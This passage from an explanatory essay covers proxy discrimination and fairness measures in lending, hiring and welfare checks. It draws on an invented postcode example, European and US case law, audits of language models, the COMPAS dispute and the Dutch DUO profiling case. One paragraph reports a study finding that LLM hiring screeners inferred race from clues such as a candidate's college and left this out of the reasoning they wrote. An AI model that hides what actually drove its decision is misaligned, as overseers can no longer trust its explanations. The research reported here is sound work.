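Another approach is to look for a causal path. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the main definitions, including one by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues under which a feature is a potential proxy if the protected trait is one of its causes. If landlords in the south turned B's families away, belonging to B is part of the reason they live in the north, and a path runs from ethnicity through postcode to the refusal. But B's grandparents may have come from abroad to work in a northern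 factory, and their descendants may have stayed nearby. The recruitment would then explain both why the city has a group B and where its members live, and it is doubtful that ethnicity caused their address. The lender cannot tell from its records which of these happened.

The definitions diverge further when living in a particular postcode itself adds risk. Suppose the largest employer in the north is closing, which adds 4 percentage points to the default rate of everyone who lives there. The default rate is then 22% in the north and still 12% in the south. The closure accounts for 4 points of this 10-point gap, and the different mix of groups accounts for the other 6. In another version of the example, only the closure affects differences in default, and the rate is 14% in the north and 10% in the south in every group.

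| Definition | Only group affects default | Group and district both do | Only district does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to use a stand-in | If the lender meant to exclude B | If the lender meant to exclude B | If the lender meant to exclude B |
| Predictive power from the protected trait | Yes | Yes, in part | No |
| Causal path from the trait | If ethnicity affects where people live | If ethnicity affects where people live | If ethnicity affects where people live |

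Only Prince and Schwarcz's definition makes the answer depend on why postcode predicts default. This seems an advantage, because a lender that responds to a factory closure is doing something different from one that uses postcode to respond to ethnicity. However, the words "at least in part" put the mixed case in the same category as the pure one, and stating that 60% of the gap comes from group would be more informative. Where only the district matters, a lender that lowered its cut-off to 12% would still refuse 80% of B. It is not using postcode as a proxy, but it may have to justify the refusals as indirect discrimination.

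Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the difference with a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Most of those charged the higher price are African American, but membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included data on everyone's race. Tschantz gives the similar example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

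Default may depend on group alone for different reasons. B's applicants may default more often because they have smaller savings. If the lender could ask about savings but does not, Prince and Schwarcz call its use of postcode "indirect" proxy discrimination, and asking should eliminate it. They call the discrimination "opaque" when the real cause is unknown or hard to measure. For example, sex predicted car accidents partly because insurers could not observe how carefully people drove. Sensors in cars now let them do so. Prince and Schwarcz call discrimination "causal" when the trait itself causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. More data will then only make the proxies for the trait more accurate. Ethnicity does not itself cause missed payments, so better data are more likely to reduce proxy discrimination in lending than in health insurance. Often several explanations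 apply at once. Women live longer than men partly because of biology, partly because fewer of them smoke, and partly for reasons nobody can measure.

Tschantz concluded that "proxy discrimination" has no single correct definition and covers a cluster of related concerns. Almost any feature is at least a weak proxy for something, so banning all proxies would prohibit nearly all classification.

### How courts treat stand-ins

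An applicant from B whom the lender refuses under the postcode rule would normally claim indirect discrimination, and the lender may then try to justify its rule. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that most algorithmic discrimination is indirect under EU law because it works through proxies.

Courts are stricter when the proxy matches the protected trait exactly. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that some uses of proxies by algorithms are also direct rather than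 indirect discrimination. The postcode rule differs from the council's rule because a fifth of each group lives in the other group's main district.

The reason for a rule can also matter. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at eye level elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the Court allowed her to rely on the directive. By the same reasoning, the 1,000 members of A in the north could complain if the lender had chosen its rule because of B.

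*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) finds no clear test in US law for variables that stand in for race. It suggests that lawmakers gradually develop caps on a decision tool's proxy power. A cap based only on how well the variables predict race would treat all three versions of the postcode example alike, including the one where the factory closure explains everything. The federal credit regulation now covers only intentional discrimination, so B's applicants would have to show that the lender used postcode in order to exclude them.

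### How auditors look for proxies

Lenders check each variable for a strong correlation with a protected trait. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, reports that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists, and that regulators have given them no concrete thresholds. Sharma works for the American online lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity.

A more systematic method is to predict the protected trait from all the other features together. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure proxy strength this way, as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In the example, postcode alone gives 0.8.

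This figure shows only that the lender could reconstruct ethnicity. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that it establishes a potential for proxy discrimination but does not measure how much occurs in a particular model. The figure is 0.8 in all three versions of the postcode example because people's addresses are the same in each.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested when proxies do the most damage. Using seven datasets, including ones on credit risk, employment and chest X-rays, they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people mattered less than researchers usually assume, while strong proxies combined with falsified outcomes could be far more harmful. This is probably because a model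 must be able to recognise a group before it can learn an error specific to that group.

Another method compares a model that includes the protected trait with one that omits it. In the mixed version of the example, living in the north adds 10 points to the predicted risk when the model omits the applicant's group, but only 4 points when the model includes it. The 6-point drop shows how much postcode was acting as a proxy for group. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* traces this test to a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of whether credit-based scores in car insurance were proxies for race or neighbourhood income. Colorado's insurance regulator adopted the test in a 2023 draft rule.

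Comparing a feature's weight before and after adding another feature can mislead when the two carry the same information. Tschantz describes ridge regression, a common statistical technique that divides the weight equally between two equally good predictors. Whichever feature the auditor starts with loses half its weight when the auditor adds the other, so it will look like a proxy for the second. Someone who knows the subject has to determine which feature is the proxy.

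Both methods also require data on each person's group, and American lenders generally may not collect race or ethnicity for credit other than mortgages. Auditors therefore estimate it, often from surname and address, and this can be circular. Suppose an auditor of the postcode rule counts everyone in the north as B and everyone in the south as A. Default rates for B and A then appear to be 18% and 12%, a gap of 6 points instead of the true 10. Refusal rates appear to be 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%. Regression cannot separate postcode from group, because they are the same variable in the auditor's data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that audits using estimated race in this way can understate real gaps or show false ones.

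An auditor can also make a gap disappear by comparing the wrong people. If she compares applicants only with others from the same district, the lender seems to treat A and B identically, since it refuses everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Grazioso and colleagues warn that controlling for a proxy can hide a disparity. They add that choosing what to control for is a value judgement, much like deciding whether a practice is justified in a case of indirect discrimination.

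A correlation computed over all applicants can miss a feature that identifies only a small part of a group. Suppose 100 members of B, and nobody from A, subscribe to a certain newspaper. The correlation between subscription and group is only about 0.1, against 0.6 for postcode, yet a flexible model could single out those 100 subscribers. Sharma's test, designed for such cases, divides a feature's values into regions, finds the region with the highest share of the group, and measures how strongly a value in that region indicates membership.

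Strength here means how many times more likely a group member is than an outsider to fall in the region. For living in the north, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. Sharma prefers this ratio to a fixed share of members because a fixed share requires far more evidence for small groups. A rule that flags a region only when 95% of the people in it belong to the group requires a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

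The lender still has to choose the ratio above which a feature counts as a proxy. Postcode, for example, would pass at a threshold of 5 but fail at 3. Sharma suggests using accepted features such as credit scores as a guide, although these also differ between groups. This is workable, but it builds existing practice into the standard. For features that fail, Sharma proposes altering the values instead of deleting the feature. Since a long credit history reveals that someone is old, a lender might cut off the highest values and keep the rest.

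Testing features one at a time misses those that reveal a trait only in combination. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by* (2025) gives an example from credit data in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. The purpose of a loan is generally weak evidence of the applicant's sex, but in this data any single applicant borrowing to buy a car is a man.

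*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) presents software that looks for proxies a finished model actually uses. It searches for components that both predict the protected trait and influence the result, and removes those that a person judges inappropriate. That person has to decide, for example, whether the model may keep using a postcode that is partly a proxy for the trait and partly a sign of local unemployment.

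### When data count as sensitive because of what they reveal

European data protection law may protect a trait before anyone has inferred it. The leading case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published part of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it may reveal someone's sexual orientation. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that publishing data that can indirectly disclose such a fact counts as processing sensitive data.

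Later rulings took the same approach to commercial data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that records of visits to websites or apps can be sensitive data if they reveal, for example, a user's health or political views. This applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data about the customer, even if no prescription is needed and the customer might be buying for someone else.

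How this applies to an ordinary address remains unclear. Anyone who guesses that an applicant from the north belongs to B will be right four times out of five. If that probability is enough, a postcode in a segregated city reveals ethnic origin, and the lender may use it only under one of the exceptions for sensitive data. But nearly every fact about a person correlates slightly with some sensitive trait, so without a minimum probability the strict rules would cover almost everything. The Court has not set a minimum. It also cannot easily limit the rules to organisations that want to know the sensitive fact, because it held in the Meta case that their aim is irrelevant.

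The rulings do not protect people whose sex or age an organisation infers, because neither is on the list of sensitive data. They have to rely on equality law, under which Britain's regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), has begun to examine proxies. It has looked at the tools employers use to choose who sees their job advertisements on LinkedIn. *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, the Open Data Institute's announcement of a talk by the EHRC's Claire Lesko, summarises the concern that seemingly neutral attributes such as current employer, education or group membership can act as proxies, and may steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. The EHRC sees a risk of indirect discrimination and has made recommendations to platforms that offer such tools.

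LinkedIn had already removed one of these attributes in Europe in June 2024, when it stopped letting advertisers select people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined. It did so after civil society groups complained that this could expose sensitive data, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU LinkedIn limits targeted ads after complaint over sensitive data use* (2024) recorded. Selecting people by employer or education raises a different problem, because it can produce a mostly male audience without revealing anything sensitive. A woman who never sees the advertisement has no refusal to complain about, so a regulator may be better placed than she is to discover the pattern.

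The EHRC also covers proxies in its guidance for public authorities, which it updated in September 2024 with examples of data that can stand in for protected characteristics. Enforcement is scattered, however. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

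### Whether an inference can invade privacy

The Court's approach conflicts with the principle, defended in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, that people may infer what they like from information they obtained legitimately. In one of the paper's examples, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Smith does not realise that this reveals his kidney failure, which he would rather Tom did not know about. Tom infers it, and it is hard to see how he has violated Smith's privacy. The paper's explanation is that someone who gives up privacy over a piece of information also gives it up over whatever follows from it.

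Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree, because they think a theory of privacy must at least allow that someone can violate a person's privacy by inferring things from what that person has made public. The dispute is over whether people can give up a claim to information without knowing that they are disclosing it. Smith could have looked up what dialysis means in any medical textbook, but a loan applicant who states her postcode cannot look up what the lender's model has learned from thousands of other people's records. It is therefore less plausible that she has given up her claim to anything beyond the postcode.

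*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* concedes that if Tom had asked about the dialysis knowing what it implied, and knowing that Smith did not, he might have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle would not apply. A lender that asks for a harmless-looking fact because applicants do not see what it reveals is in a similar position. The principle is also limited to correct inferences. The lender's guess about ethnicity would be wrong for the 1,000 members of A in the north, who may object to the mistake even if nobody has invaded their privacy.

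### What language models infer from ordinary text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draw such inferences from what a person writes. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked models to infer eight attributes, including age, place of residence and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" pointed to Melbourne, where this traffic manoeuvre is typical. Removing explicit mentions of places and other identifying details made the guesses less accurate but did not stop them.

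A model may also infer a user's traits without being asked to. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández wrote artificial conversations containing stereotypical cues and examined both the models' answers and their internal states. The models inferred demographic traits from the cues, and for some groups the inference persisted even when the user explicitly claimed a different identity. Users therefore cannot always correct a wrong inference by stating their identity.

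When a lender asks applicants to explain their finances in their own words, removing names and addresses may not be enough, because the remaining text can still reveal where someone grew up or how old they are. Results from the audits are mixed on whether models then treat people differently.

### Audits by name and dialect

Auditors usually take a CV or loan application, change only the applicant's name or stated group, and compare the model's answers. Early audits often found that models disadvantaged Black applicants. In a 2024 experiment with real mortgage data, Donald Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Instructing the model to avoid bias almost removed the gap in approvals.

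More recent hiring audits often find that models favour women, while their results on race differ:

- Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B score about 361,000 randomised CVs. The models gave women higher scores than men but gave Black men lower ones. For otherwise similar candidates, this changed the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.
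- David Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs for 70 occupations, and swapped the names to rule out differences in quality. The models picked the candidate with the female name 56.9% of the time. They also tended to pick whichever candidate came first.
- Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, they found little or no gap. When they added a real company's description and told the model to be selective, gaps in interview rates reached 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

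Black men did worse in An's audit and Black candidates did better in Karvonen and Marks's, so neither result supports a general rule about models and race. The differences between the tests suggest that the wording of the task matters a great deal, and an employer cannot assume that a model that passed a laboratory test will behave the same way under the employer's own instructions. Favouring women or Black candidates is no defence for an employer either, since the law on direct discrimination also protects men and white applicants. Newer models have since replaced all those named here, and the direction of the gap may have changed again.

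Karvonen and Marks also found that models picked up race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended, but did not mention this in the reasoning they wrote out before answering. Neither deleting names nor reading the explanations would therefore have been enough. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns in the models' internal activity that represent race and gender, and neutralised them. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. Unlike deleting ethnicity in the postcode example, this method acts on the trait after the model has inferred it. It requires access to the model's internals, which most employers who rent a commercial model do not have.

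An audit that reports only the overall gap may miss discrimination. *PopResume* (2026) separates the routes by which a trait affects a CV's score, such as real differences in qualifications and proxies unrelated to the job. In some configurations the effects cancelled each other out, so the system looked fair overall although substantial effects remained. A screener might, for example, add two points for a woman's name and deduct four for a career break. If half of the women and none of the men had taken a break, equally qualified men and women would have the same average score. But women without a break would score two points more than the men, and women with a break would score two points less. *PopResume* also confirms that models can discriminate between CVs with all explicit demographic information removed.

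Dialect works as a proxy for race even when the content is identical. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues presented models including GPT-4 with the same statements in African American English and in standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of the standard American English speakers. The newer models gave much more positive answers when asked directly about African Americans, so a test that names the group would have missed the bias.

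German results differ on this last point. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with their standard German versions. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and showed the same bias in its decisions. The bias was stronger when the prompt said that the person spoke a dialect than when it quoted them in dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid open prejudice about race without giving the same attention to prejudice about German dialects. Region of origin is not a protected ground in EU equality law, so these speakers would find it harder to bring a claim.

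### What a stored profile changes

Many chatbots now store information about users from earlier conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests when the only stored information was the user's name, which varied. The quality of the answers was essentially the same across names. Differences that reflected a harmful stereotype occurred in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for older models on some tasks, particularly open-ended ones such as writing a story.

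Advice about money may depend more on the user's identity. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), by Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues, gave models a description of the user and set them different tasks. On a standard test of knowledge, the description made a negligible and mostly random difference. When the user asked what salary to request in a job negotiation, the models gave markedly different advice depending on sex, ethnicity and migration status. A woman who follows such advice may earn less even though no employer has treated her worse. She would have to compare her answer with a man's to notice. The descriptions stated these traits explicitly, but a chatbot with memory can often infer them from earlier conversations.

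Such profiles are harder to audit than CVs. On a CV, an auditor can change the name and leave everything else alone, but a year of conversations contains hundreds of details that correlate with a person's sex or origin. If the auditor changes only the explicit statement of sex, the model can still infer the original sex from the other details. If she changes those as well, the two profiles differ in ways that may be relevant to the question, such as the user's occupation or experience. She then has to decide, as with the postcode, which differences the model may take into account.

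## Measuring equal treatment

After deciding which differences between applicants may count, an auditor still has to decide what should be equal across groups. This could be the share of applicants approved, the meaning of a score, or the chance of refusing someone who would have repaid. The invented lender does well on one of these standards and badly on the others.

### The measures, computed on the lending example

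Equal approval, also called statistical or demographic parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group: P(approved given A) = P(approved given B). P(approved given A) is the share of group A's applicants that the lender approves.

Calibration requires people with the same score to default at the same observed rate in every group. For groups A and B, this means that P(default given *s* and A) = P(default given *s* and B) for each score *s*.

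Equal error rates require both groups to have the same wrongful refusal rate, P(refused given would repay), and the same wrongful approval rate, P(approved given would default).

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Approval rate | 4,000 of 5,000 (80%) | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) | No |
| Default rate, low-risk band | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | Yes |
| Default rate, high-risk band | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | Yes |
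| Wrongful refusal rate | 700 of 4,500 (15.6%) | 2,100 of 4,000 (52.5%) | No |
| Wrongful approval rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | No |
| Correct decisions overall | 4,100 of 5,000 (82%) | 2,800 of 5,000 (56%) | No |

The score is calibrated, but a creditworthy applicant from B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one from A. The wrongful approval rate, which is the share of future defaulters who are given loans, is 40% for A and 10% for B.

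Most of these measures have a conditional version, which compares only applicants who are alike in some factor that the auditor accepts as legitimate. Within each risk band, approval rates are the same in A and B, so the lender passes if the auditor accepts the band as legitimate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that the conditional measure rules out nothing if every variable counts as legitimate.

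### The COMPAS dispute

The choice between these measures became publicly controversial in May 2016 because of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that its scores predicted equally well for both groups. ProPublica's own tables largely support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019)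 found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the error rates. ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about their figures but disagreed about which measure mattered.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Researchers soon showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves this using only school algebra, with average scores in place of error rates. It requires that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default do too. Suppose the invented lender had a score that met this condition and was also calibrated.

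1. If 100 people have a score of 30% and the score is calibrated, 30 of them default. Their scores also add up to 30. Across a whole group, the scores therefore add up to the number of defaulters, which is 500 in A and 1,000 in B.
2. Let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* the average score of people who would default. By assumption, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups.
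3. A has 4,500 repayers and 500 defaulters, so 4,500*x* + 500*y* = 500. Dividing by 500 gives 9*x* + *y* = 1.
4. B has 4,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters, so 4,000*x* + 1,000*y* = 1,000. Dividing by 1,000 gives 4*x* + *y* = 1.
5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 5*x* = 0, so *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.

Every repayer would then have a score of 0% and every defaulter a score of 100%. That would be perfect prediction, which no real lender can achieve. The invented lender's repayers have an average score of 8.9% in A and 18.1% in B.

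The conflict disappears if the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of defaulters. The equations for A and B are then identical, and many values of *x* and *y* satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it also applies to a loan officer's estimates.

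For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that shows where the gap comes from. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and *m* the wrongful approval rate. In a group of *N* people, the lender refuses *pN*(1 − *m*) defaulters. For every *v* defaulters it refuses, it also refuses 1 − *v* repayers. Dividing the number of refused repayers by the group's (1 − *p*)*N* repayers gives:

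wrongful refusal rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For A this is 1/9 × 7/3 × 0.6, or 15.6%, and for B it is 1/4 × 7/3 × 0.9, or 52.5%. Even if the lender missed the same share of defaulters in both groups, B's rate would be 2.25 times A's, because the first factor is 1/4 instead of 1/9. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The error rates therefore could not all be equal wherever a high score was equally reliable for both groups.

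### What equal approval would cost

The invented lender could raise B's approval rate to 80% by lending to 2,000 of the 3,000 applicants in B's high-risk band. Of these new borrowers, 1,400 would repay and 600 would default, tripling total defaults from 300 to 900. If the lender earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €900 on each default, as before, the new loans would lose €400,000 and turn its €300,000 profit into a €100,000 loss. The 600 borrowers who default may also be worse off than if the lender had refused them.

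The lender could equalise approval more cheaply by refusing 2,000 low-risk applicants from A. This would cost it €100,000 in lost profit, deny loans to 1,900 people who would have repaid, and help nobody in B. The equal approval measure does not distinguish between these two policies.

Equalising the wrongful refusal rate would require even more lending. To bring B's rate down to 15.6%, the lender would have to approve about 2,110 of B's high-risk applicants, about 630 of whom would default. It would then approve 82% of B's applicants, a larger share than of A's, and its wrongful approval rate for B would rise from 10% to 73%.

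In all these cases the lender treats applicants with the same estimated risk differently depending on their group, which EU law would probably regard as direct discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved more generally, for decisions about detaining defendants before trial, that the rule with the best immediate results applies one threshold to everyone when there is no fairness constraint. If detention rates or rates of wrongful detention must be equal across groups, the best rule generally has a separate threshold for each group.

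They also estimated that if judges in Broward County detained 30% of defendants, requiring equal detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by about 9%, and requiring equal rates of wrongful detention would raise it by about 7%. With a single threshold, judges would avoid this increase but would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who would not have committed a violent crime, they would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. These estimates leave out long-term effects, such as the effect of detention on jobs and families. The estimates also use arrests to measure crime, and arrests depend partly on where the police look.

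Applying one threshold to a calibrated score does not prove that a lender treats people fairly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues described how a decision-maker could discriminate on purpose by ignoring information. Suppose the lender stopped looking at the records of B's applicants and gave each of them B's average risk of 20%. The score would still be calibrated, because 20% of them do default. But the lender would reject everyone in B, including the 2,000 low-risk applicants it now approves, because 20% is above its 10% cut-off. Anyone checking calibration therefore also has to check whether the lender used the information it had about each group equally well.

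### Why the base rates differ

People who disagree about the right measure often disagree about why 20% of B's applicants default but only 10% of A's do. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) argues that different beliefs about the world call for different measures. The difference in the lender's default rates has at least three possible explanations.

**The records are wrong.** Perhaps staff record late payments by B's borrowers as defaults but give A's borrowers more time. If half of B's recorded defaulters in each band repaid in full, B's true default rate is 10%, the same as A's. The true rate in B's high-risk band is then 15%, but the audit uses the recorded rate of 30% and finds the score calibrated. Tests of calibration and equal error rates both use recorded outcomes, so neither would reveal the mistake. Equal approval does not use recorded outcomes,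 so it is most attractive when there is reason to distrust them.

**The records are accurate, but the difference they show results from injustice.** Applicants from group B may have smaller savings because employers paid them less. A calibrated score then describes their risk correctly. Deborah Hellman argues that there is a duty not to compound earlier injustice, and someone who accepts that duty has a reason to prefer equal approval rates.

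If the records are right and the difference between the groups is nobody's fault, calibration seems a reasonable demand. B's applicants may, for example, simply be younger on average, with less experience of managing money. Equal error rates may still appeal to someone who thinks that a person who would repay should not run a higher risk of refusal because others in the group would not repay.

The measures do not show which explanation is true, so an auditor needs other evidence, such as how staff record late payments or what employers pay. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts (2023) found that assumptions about this often stay implicit, both in fairness measures and in the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice.

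### Measures that preserve inequality

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) proposes sorting the measures by whether a model that predicts the recorded outcome without error would always satisfy them. Those it would always satisfy are called "bias preserving", because a model can satisfy them while reproducing whatever inequality the records contain. Those it can fail are called "bias transforming".

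With an error-free model, the invented lender would approve 4,500 applicants from A (90%) and 4,000 from B (80%). The model would be calibrated and have error rates of zero for both groups, so calibration and equal error rates are bias-preserving measures. It would fail equal approval, so that measure is bias-transforming. Wachter and colleagues classified 13 of 20 measures listed in a 2018 review as bias-preserving.

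The algorithm that replaced school-leaving exams in England in 2020 illustrates the danger of judging an algorithm by how well it reproduces the past. It adjusted students' grades to match their school's earlier results, so it did well by that measure, but a strong student at a school with weak results could not get the grade she deserved.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to change unequal conditions, and that preserving measures fit this aim badly. An organisation that uses preserving measures to make decisions in a field marked by inequality may give claimants initial evidence of discrimination, and would then have to justify the disparity. Wachter and colleagues recommend transforming measures, in particular a conditional form of equal approval. The organisation would choose a factor such as income, publish its choice, and check that approval rates are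 equal between groups among people with similar incomes.

One objection is that testing a measure on an error-free model reveals little about its effect on a real one. Equal error rates count as preserving by this test, but enforcing an equal wrongful refusal rate would require more new loans to B than enforcing equal approval would. The label "preserving" describes what a measure assumes about the records, not how much enforcing it would change lending decisions.

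The word "bias" may also imply an injustice where there is none. If B's higher default rate results only from age, a model that reproduces it does not obviously preserve an injustice. Wachter and colleagues define bias neutrally and accept that someone who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality can reject their argument. But someone may object to only some inequalities, and the test does not distinguish those from the rest.

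Transforming measures can also do harm. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that lenders who blindly enforce equal approval may drive people in the disadvantaged group into bankruptcy, and that developers may pick the conditions that suit them. They answer that published choices can at least be challenged. That is a good reason to publish them, but it doesn't settle which choices are right.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) suggests moving from formal to substantive fairness instead of choosing between formulas. The invented lender might change the decision itself, for instance by offering refused applicants a small first loan to help them build a record. The error rates would still differ, but an error would do the applicant less harm.

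Grazioso and colleagues explain that neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act specifies how to measure bias. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in fields such as credit and public benefits apply only from 2 December 2027. These duties include examining data for bias.

### Checks on student grants in the Netherlands

Welfare agencies use similar scores to decide whom to investigate for fraud. In this setting, the equivalent of a wrongful refusal is an investigation of someone who did nothing wrong. DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents and checks whether they do.

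From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple risk profile to help select students for these checks. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the profile scored more than 350,000 students on three features. Students in vocational education, younger students and students registered close to their parents' address got higher scores. A staff member then went through each region's list from the highest score down and picked students for a home visit.

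DUO did not record students' origin, and early evidence of discrimination relied on surnames. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed group totals that Statistics Netherlands supplied in 2024. For 2014, the table compares students of Dutch origin with students who have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

| Stage | How many times as likely |
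|---|---:|
| The profile rated the student high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff picked the student for a visit | 6.2 |
| Staff picked the student, among those rated high risk | 5.5 |
| Staff picked the student, among those rated low risk | 1.8 |
| The student had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

The profile did not use origin, but it still produced a disparity because lower vocational education and living close to one's parents both correlate with a non-European background. The larger disparity arose when staff chose students from the list. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and pointed to working instructions as a possible cause. Under these instructions, for example, staff did not visit student houses and looked for students registered with relatives. Correcting the score would not have been enough to remove the disparity, since students with the same risk rating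 still had very different chances of a visit.

The audit also shows how the choice of measure depends on the available data. Holstege and colleagues compared the shares of each group rated high risk, the equivalent of equal approval, because EU law on indirect discrimination concerns such effects. Error-based measures would have required knowing how many students in each group misused the grant, which Algorithm Audit could not establish because DUO's random checks had covered too few students.

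Different measures can support opposite conclusions about which group was treated worse. Suppose staff made 10 visits to students of Dutch origin, 5 of which found nothing. If the ratios in the table all refer to shares of grant holders, an equally large non-European group would have had 62 visits, 15 of which found nothing. More innocent students in the non-European group would have been visited, but each visit would also have been more likely to find misuse. An auditor who looked only at the success rate of visits might conclude that DUO had visited students of Dutch origin on weaker grounds. That conclusion would assume that inspectors judged their findings in the same way for everyone, which the audit could not test.

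In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. The technology news site Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority had found DUO's use of the profile unlawful because the criteria had no objective justification. Amnesty's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering DUO* (2024) went further, describing the profiling as discrimination on grounds of both race and socio-economic status. It also pointed to plans to bring risk profiling back.

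### Amsterdam's Smart Check

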